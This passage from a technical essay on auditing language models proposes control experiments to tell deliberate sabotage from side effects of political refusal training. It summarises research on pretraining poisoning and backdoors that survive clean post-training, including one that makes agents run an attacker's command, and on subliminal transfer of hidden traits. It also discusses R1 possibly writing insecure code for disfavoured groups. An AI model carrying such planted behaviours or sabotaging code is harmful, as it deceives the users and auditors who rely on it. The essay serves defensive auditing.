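Political training does not so easily explain why CrowdStrike saw largely the same pattern, often in a stronger form, in the 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. That model censored only 0.15% of the questions in Naseh and colleagues' test, and Casademunt and colleagues dropped it from their study because it gave far fewer falsehoods than R1. If political training made R1's code worse, the Llama model seems to have picked up that weakness while learning almost none of the censorship. R1's answers may have carried the association in some less obvious way, or the Llama model may have had the weakness before DeepSeek trained it. An auditor could check the second possibility without training a model, by giving CrowdStrike's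 prompts to the Llama model that DeepSeek started from.

### A proposed test for sabotage or side effect

An experiment could test whether training a model to refuse political questions can make its code less secure, and how the result would differ from that of deliberate sabotage. Nobody appears to have run it. The auditor would train four versions of a control from one base model with the same open recipe. Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient base because the Tulu 3 recipe works on it unchanged.

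| Version | Added training examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary answers to questions about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong | Shows the effect of seeing the names |
| Political refusal | Refusals and stock statements in reply to the same questions, with no code | Tests the proposed side effect |
| Neutral refusal | Refusals of questions about invented organisations, with no code | Tests whether politics matters |
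| Sabotage | The plain version's answers, plus insecure code for the sensitive groups | Shows what a planted behaviour looks like |

All four versions receive the same total number of examples and the same amount of ordinary coding practice. They then attempt the same coding tasks for the sensitive groups, the invented organisations, and some groups absent from the added examples, as well as with no customer named. The grader should see the code with all names replaced, so that it can't judge a Uyghur website more severely than a football one. The auditor should count refusals separately and compare security only on tasks that every version completed.

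If the political refusal version writes less secure code for the sensitive groups than the plain version, the side effect is real, at least in a small model. If the neutral refusal version does the same for its invented organisations, politics is probably irrelevant, and teaching a model to refuse requests that mention a name is enough to make its code for that name less secure. If only the sabotage version shows a gap, the auditor has ruled out refusal training as the cause and shown that the test can detect a planted behaviour.

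The experiment could also show how to tell a side effect from narrow sabotage. A side effect should probably be strongest for the names that the model refuses most often, and it should also worsen other work for those groups, such as translation or code unrelated to security. Narrow sabotage might add security flaws and leave everything else intact. The auditor could then look for these patterns in R1. In one published example, R1's code for a customer in Tibet was not valid PHP, which looks more like a general decline in quality than a hidden weakness. But this is only one example, and a careful saboteur could imitate a general decline.

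With 1,000 answers for the sensitive groups and 1,000 for no named customer, the standard error would be about 1.9 points for one version's gap at rates like R1's, and about 2.6 points for the difference between two versions' gaps. That is small enough to detect an effect of 8 points. Training three runs of each version through SFT and DPO would produce 12 models and cost about $6,500 at the prices given earlier. However, R1 has 671 billion weights and reasons before it answers. A positive result in an 8B model would show that the side effect is possible, but a negative result would not rule out that it requires reasoning or a larger model. The auditor should add at least one pair of versions trained on written-out reasoning.

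### Evidence of intent

Even a perfect control would show only that the developer's post-training caused a difference. Alibaba's model would give the same answers about Tiananmen Square whether managers ordered the censorship, annotators avoided the subject on their own, or the company copied answers from a model that already avoided it.

Haselhorst and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether their result shows intent. In one appendix they write that it gives "high confidence" that Alibaba deliberately trained the behaviour into Qwen. Elsewhere they say that comparing a base model with its chat model cannot establish intent, and they claim only that the behaviour arose in post-training. Their experiment supports only this narrower claim.

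For political censorship, documents are better evidence of intent than any model comparison. Pan and Xu quote a public report by China's internet regulator on a 2025 campaign in which companies including 360 improved their models' ability to block politically sensitive content. They also cite an account of regulators auditing how models answer political questions. Therefore, some restriction in the industry is certainly deliberate, although these documents do not show how Alibaba trained a particular Qwen model.

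No comparable document explains R1's insecure code. DeepSeek has a legal reason to refuse requests from Falun Gong, but not to answer them with faulty code. Training records that paired the group's name with deliberately flawed programs would be strong evidence of sabotage. Without such records, an auditor could look for details too specific to arise by accident. Suppose the model repeatedly wrote code for one ministry that sent the ministry's passwords to the same unfamiliar internet address, but never did so for other customers. Political refusal training would be a very unlikely cause, and someone, though not necessarily the developer, would almost certainly have planted the behavior.

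## Behaviours that the developer's model and the controls share

If the controls have the same behaviour as the developer's model, comparing them shows no difference in that behaviour. The auditor then either attributes it to ordinary post-training or never notices it.

Even a partial overlap can mislead. Suppose a clean control would show a behaviour at rate *c*₀, but contamination closes a share *s* of the gap between *c*₀ and the developer's rate *d*. The auditor then measures

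*d* − *c* = (1 − *s*)(*d* − *c*₀).

If the developer's model has a rate of 45%, an uncontaminated control would have a rate of 5%, and contamination closes 80% of that gap, the contaminated control's rate is 37%. The developer's model then exceeds the control by 8 points instead of 40.

One contaminated control among several can hide a behaviour. In the invented audit with control rates of 5%, 7%, 6% and 10%, the prediction interval ended at about 14.7%, so a rate of 30% in the developer's model was clearly unusual. If contamination raised the fourth control's rate to 26%, the controls' mean would be 11% and their standard deviation about 10 points. The interval would then extend to about 47%, so the developer's model would no longer look unusual at 30%.

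### Behaviour that survives from pretraining

The controls and the developer's model start from the same base, so they may all inherit a behaviour from it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a behaviour survives post-training. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from documents written to plant a behaviour, and then put each model through clean SFT and DPO.

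| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeats the text of its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, most clearly in models with more than 1 billion weights |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefers a certain product or states a certain falsehood | No | Survived |

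The gibberish survived even when the planted text made up 0.001% of the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, so a larger corpus may give little protection. But the study did not test realistic post-training, and it suggests further clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

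The last behaviour in the table is the closest to a political slant, because it needs no trigger and affects every user who asks about the subject. For example, training on one kind of planted document made the model recommend HP printers over Epson printers. A large amount of state media in the pretraining text might similarly shift a model's account of a government, without an attacker. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues planted simulated conversations that always favoured the same side, while news reports are prose and the corpus also contains competing accounts.

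Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that ordinary prose can also plant a lasting behaviour. They studied agents, which are models that run commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made them run an attacker's command. Their clean post-training followed the structure of the OLMo 3 recipe, with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger and measured the share of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, this share was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A different kind of trigger had a final rate of only about 10%. Without a trigger, the model almost never produced the command.

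An auditor making a control does, in effect, the same clean post-training, so both the control and the developer's model would have the backdoor.

Testing the base model might not expose the problem either. The rate was low after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format, and rose sharply after SFT. An auditor would therefore find the behaviour rare in the base model and common in both the control and the developer's model, a pattern that benign behaviours such as refusing harmful requests also show.

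### Chat data in late pretraining

A developer's own preferences can also enter the released base model. The later part of pretraining may include instructions and worked reasoning, as it did in the OLMo 3 project. If a developer took some of that material from its own chat model, the base could learn the chat model's refusals and stock statements before post-training began, and every control would start with them.

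An auditor using the three-way comparison would correctly attribute such a behaviour to the base, but could easily misread that result, because the developer would still have chosen the data that caused the behaviour. An auditor who wants to know what the developer did beyond post-training should therefore not treat the base as neutral.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a base model was trained on such data. One that readily follows the developer's chat template, or introduces itself as the developer's assistant, may have been, but ordinary pretraining text could have the same effect because chatbot conversations are now common on the web. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether planted behaviours persist differently when pretraining includes a late stage of selected data.

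### The developer's answers in open datasets

A control can also learn a behaviour from training on answers written by the developer's models. This is a practical problem when auditing Chinese models, because those models' answers are a convenient source of training data. In the table, the risk applies to an audit of a Qwen model. OpenAssistant, which Zhang and colleagues used for clean post-training, instead consists of conversations that volunteers wrote.

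| Open dataset | Who wrote the answers | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Dolci | Many came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, including the preferred answers in many preference pairs | High |
| Tulu 3, SFT data | People and leading models, with GPT-4o writing most of the new answers | Lower, but the auditor should check the older parts |
| Tulu 3, preference data | Several models for each prompt | Depends on the models, so the auditor should check each answer's source |
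| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Low |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Low |

The risk that a control shares the behaviour under investigation depends on whether any answers in its training dataset show that behaviour, and much less on how many Chinese answers the dataset contains. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, training on ten censored answers about Taiwan was enough to make a model censor, while the models that DeepSeek trained on data from R1 censored almost nothing. For political censorship, an auditor can search the dataset for the relevant subjects and read the matching answers.

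That search is harder for a behaviour with no obvious subject. For example, DeepSeek's Llama model may have learned from R1's answers to write less secure code for disfavoured groups, as R1 does. If so, a control trained on those answers could learn it too, and an auditor who looked only for political content would probably miss the answers responsible. Ettinger and colleagues' filter for Chinese political values in Dolci's reasoning data has the same limit, since it can remove only what it detects.

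Contamination can also come from a public dataset used to train both the developer's chat model and the auditor's model. If someone had tampered with that dataset, both models would learn the behaviour without either learning from the other.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of them. The student starts from the same model as the teacher. When asked for its favourite animal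 after fine-tuning, the student often names the cat.

The effect's strength depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on about 26,000 number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a preference for cats. A student trained with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

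Nief and colleagues had also found no transfer with full fine-tuning and wrongly concluded that LoRA was responsible for the whole effect. Feng and colleagues show that full fine-tuning on 500,000 different examples transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect, so the students needed variety and not just longer training.

These results make adapters a poor choice for a control whose data includes the developer's answers, even though they save money. Full fine-tuning is safer with small datasets, but it may offer less protection at the scale of Tulu 3's SFT data, which has more than 900,000 examples. However, one biased teacher wrote all the answers in Feng and colleagues' experiments, while a real dataset mixes answers from many sources.

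Preference data can also transmit a trait. Feng and colleagues took public pairs of answers and kept those where telling the teacher model to love owls most increased its preference for the chosen answer. Student models trained on these pairs with DPO could acquire the love of owls, although nobody had written the answers for that purpose.

#### Conditional behaviour

Because a fondness for cats is far simpler than a backdoor, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on number lists from the teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with men's names or no name. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

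To get this result, the researchers selected the number lists most characteristic of the teacher and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Published datasets normally contain only the text. A student trained on the number lists alone first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers reached at most 17.0%. Dolci's SFT data for the Think model has about 2.3 million examples in total, from many sources. A control is therefore fairly unlikely to acquire a backdoor this way, though a different behaviour or kind of text might transfer more easily.

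#### The importance of a shared base

Subliminal learning is a particular concern for controls because it works best when the teacher and student come from the same base model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found transfer only in that case. Dubiński's team saw the same thing when they taught a Qwen teacher to count letters and trained students on its unrelated answers. One Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as before training, although it could learn to count letters when taught directly.

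*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named the cat in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

But a different base does not protect completely. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small base models on number lists and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise over the matched control in those cases.

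| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

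Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak. Exceptions included a 61-point rise between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. That method requires access to the teacher during training, so it differs from training a control on published answers.

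Biases may pass between model families more easily through ordinary sentences than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a biased teacher model answered everyday instructions, and a filter and a judge model then removed every answer they recognised as biased. Students from other families still picked up the teacher's preference, apparently from faint traces in the remaining answers that careful readers can often find.

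A control is therefore most at risk when it is trained from the developer's base on answers from the chat model under audit. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes Qwen3-8B-Base on Dolci to investigate Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Many of Dolci's preferred answers come from Qwen3-32B, which has a different base in the same family. The experiments with different sizes of Pythia suggest that hidden transfer from Qwen3-32B would usually be weaker than from Qwen3-8B itself, but the auditor could not rule it out.

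A control can have the trait without showing it on a direct question, so the auditor also has to look for it in the right setting. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard system prompt (the general instruction placed before a conversation). At one adapter size, the students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without a system prompt. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mention the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

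### Cleaner data and better tests of the base

The simplest precaution is to train at least some controls on answers from people or unrelated models. For a Qwen model, Tulu 3's SFT data avoids contamination better than Dolci does, but it is a worse match for how developers now train reasoning models.

An auditor can avoid much of this conflict by keeping Dolci's prompts and having an unrelated model write new answers to replace Qwen's and DeepSeek's. Training one control on the original answers and another on the new ones would then test directly for contamination. Dubiński and colleagues did something similar when they trained a comparison student on the same prompts with answers from a model that had not learned to count letters. The auditor also needs to check the replacement model, because it may itself have learned from Qwen's answers.

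Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly appeared until the model had learned the chat format, so prompting the base may not be enough to reveal such a behaviour. The auditor could give the base brief chat training on a few human-written conversations. If the suspected behaviour then appears, the developer's answers cannot have caused it. The chat training itself might have, so the auditor should give another base the same training for comparison.

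### The same recipe on a second base

A second-base control is a chat model that the auditor makes by applying the same open recipe to a base model from another developer. In each row of the table, the developer's model shows the behaviour.

| Developer's base | Control | Second-base control | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The developer's post-training introduced something that the open recipe does not |
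| Yes | No | No | The behaviour came from pretraining, and the open recipe removes it but the developer's post-training did not |
| Yes | Yes | No | The behaviour came from pretraining and survives both kinds of post-training |
| No | Yes | No | The base had the behaviour in a dormant form, or a hidden trait passed from the developer's answers to a control with the same base |
| No | Yes | Yes | Any assistant training produces the behaviour, or the open data visibly contains it |
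| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both bases may have learned it from similar web text, so the auditor should test the second base before post-training |

If the second-base control shows the behaviour and the first control does not, the behaviour probably comes from the second base, and the result is weak evidence about the developer's model.

The entries are rarely a clean yes or no, and the auditor should judge them with the same intervals as any other rates. A behaviour may also be absent from the second base for a mundane reason. For example, a model that knows little Chinese may never produce a stock phrase that Qwen produces in Chinese. Testing a third base would help show which of the first two is unusual.

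Two rows have more than one possible explanation, and the auditor can use four controls to decide between them. The auditor trains each of the two bases twice, once on the open data with the developer's answers and once on the same prompts with an unrelated model's answers. Itzhak and colleagues similarly swapped two datasets between two bases. If the behaviour was dormant in the first base, both controls built on that base should show it, whoever wrote the answers. If a hidden trait passed through the data, only the first base trained on the developer's answers should show it strongly. If the cause was visible contamination, the behaviour should appear only in the two controls trained on the developer's answers. If it was an ordinary effect of assistant training, all four controls should show it.

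The four controls would cost roughly $2,200 at the earlier price of about $540 for an 8B control trained through SFT and DPO, plus the cost of writing new answers. Controls on a second base leave many possible causes untested unless there are also controls on the developer's own base. For this reason, the Llama control for the Qwen2.5 censorship finding could not rule out Qwen's pretraining as the cause.

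### Why agreement among references can hide a behaviour

An auditor with several references might trust a difference only if it appears against nearly all of them. This is a sensible way to remove false alarms, since one reference may have a quirk that the others lack. For example, if only one reference censors questions about China, an uncensored suspect will stand out only against that reference.

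The same rule can discard a real finding when some of the references are contaminated. Suppose the developer's model censors a subject, and two of five references learned to do so from its answers. The developer's model will then differ from only the three clean references, and an auditor who requires a difference from at least four will dismiss the finding.

A better approach is to look for what the references that match the developer's model have in common, and what the others have in common. If two of five references match, and they are the only ones trained on the developer's model's answers, contamination is a plausible explanation. This is still weak evidence, because a random choice of two references from five would pick out that pair one time in ten. With ten references, five of them trained on those answers, a random choice of five would pick out exactly those five only one time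 in 252.

When every reference model has the behaviour, no rule about agreement among them helps. If they all inherited it from the base model, the auditor needs a comparison model from outside the family.

### Comparing unrelated models

The crosscoder study by Jiralerspong and Bricken compared such models directly. A standard crosscoder tends to describe two models with features they share, so the researchers reserved some features for each model. A reserved feature can help reconstruct only that model's activations. They trained this version on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

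Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the model produced propaganda, and when they reversed the feature, the answer became more truthful. The nearest equivalent change in Llama had almost no effect. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism likewise changed Llama's answers but not Qwen's.

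The researchers also applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and found another feature for alignment with the Party in the DeepSeek model. They expected the political features from earlier research, but did not expect a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that made the model refuse requests for copyrighted text. This suggests that the method can find differences nobody thought to test for.

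Llama is useful to an auditor because it does not share Qwen's base. Other Qwen fine-tunes would share any slant from Qwen's pretraining, so comparing with them would hide it. A comparison with Llama can still reveal the slant, unless Llama learned the same one from similar web text.

However, the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and post-training. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that when a feature is found only in Qwen, Llama has no matching direction for the concept but may still have the concept. Llama is also not a neutral standard, since it has a political feature of its own.

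Most features that seemed to belong to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the settings and random seed. The broad feature for alignment with the Party appeared in all five runs, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in two or three.

The method is therefore better at suggesting what to investigate than at finding the cause. For example, the DeepSeek model's name indicates that DeepSeek built it from a Qwen3-8B model. Its political feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining, from R1's answers or, if DeepSeek started with the chat model, from Alibaba's post-training.

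An auditor could train Qwen3-8B-Base with an open recipe that contains no answers from Chinese models and look for the feature in the resulting model. Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble applying their method to a base and its own fine-tune, so comparing the new control with Llama, as they did for Alibaba's model, would be safer. If the feature appeared and had the same effect on the control's answers, pretraining would be the most likely source. If it did not appear in several runs, the auditor would have reason to examine what Alibaba and DeepSeek added later.
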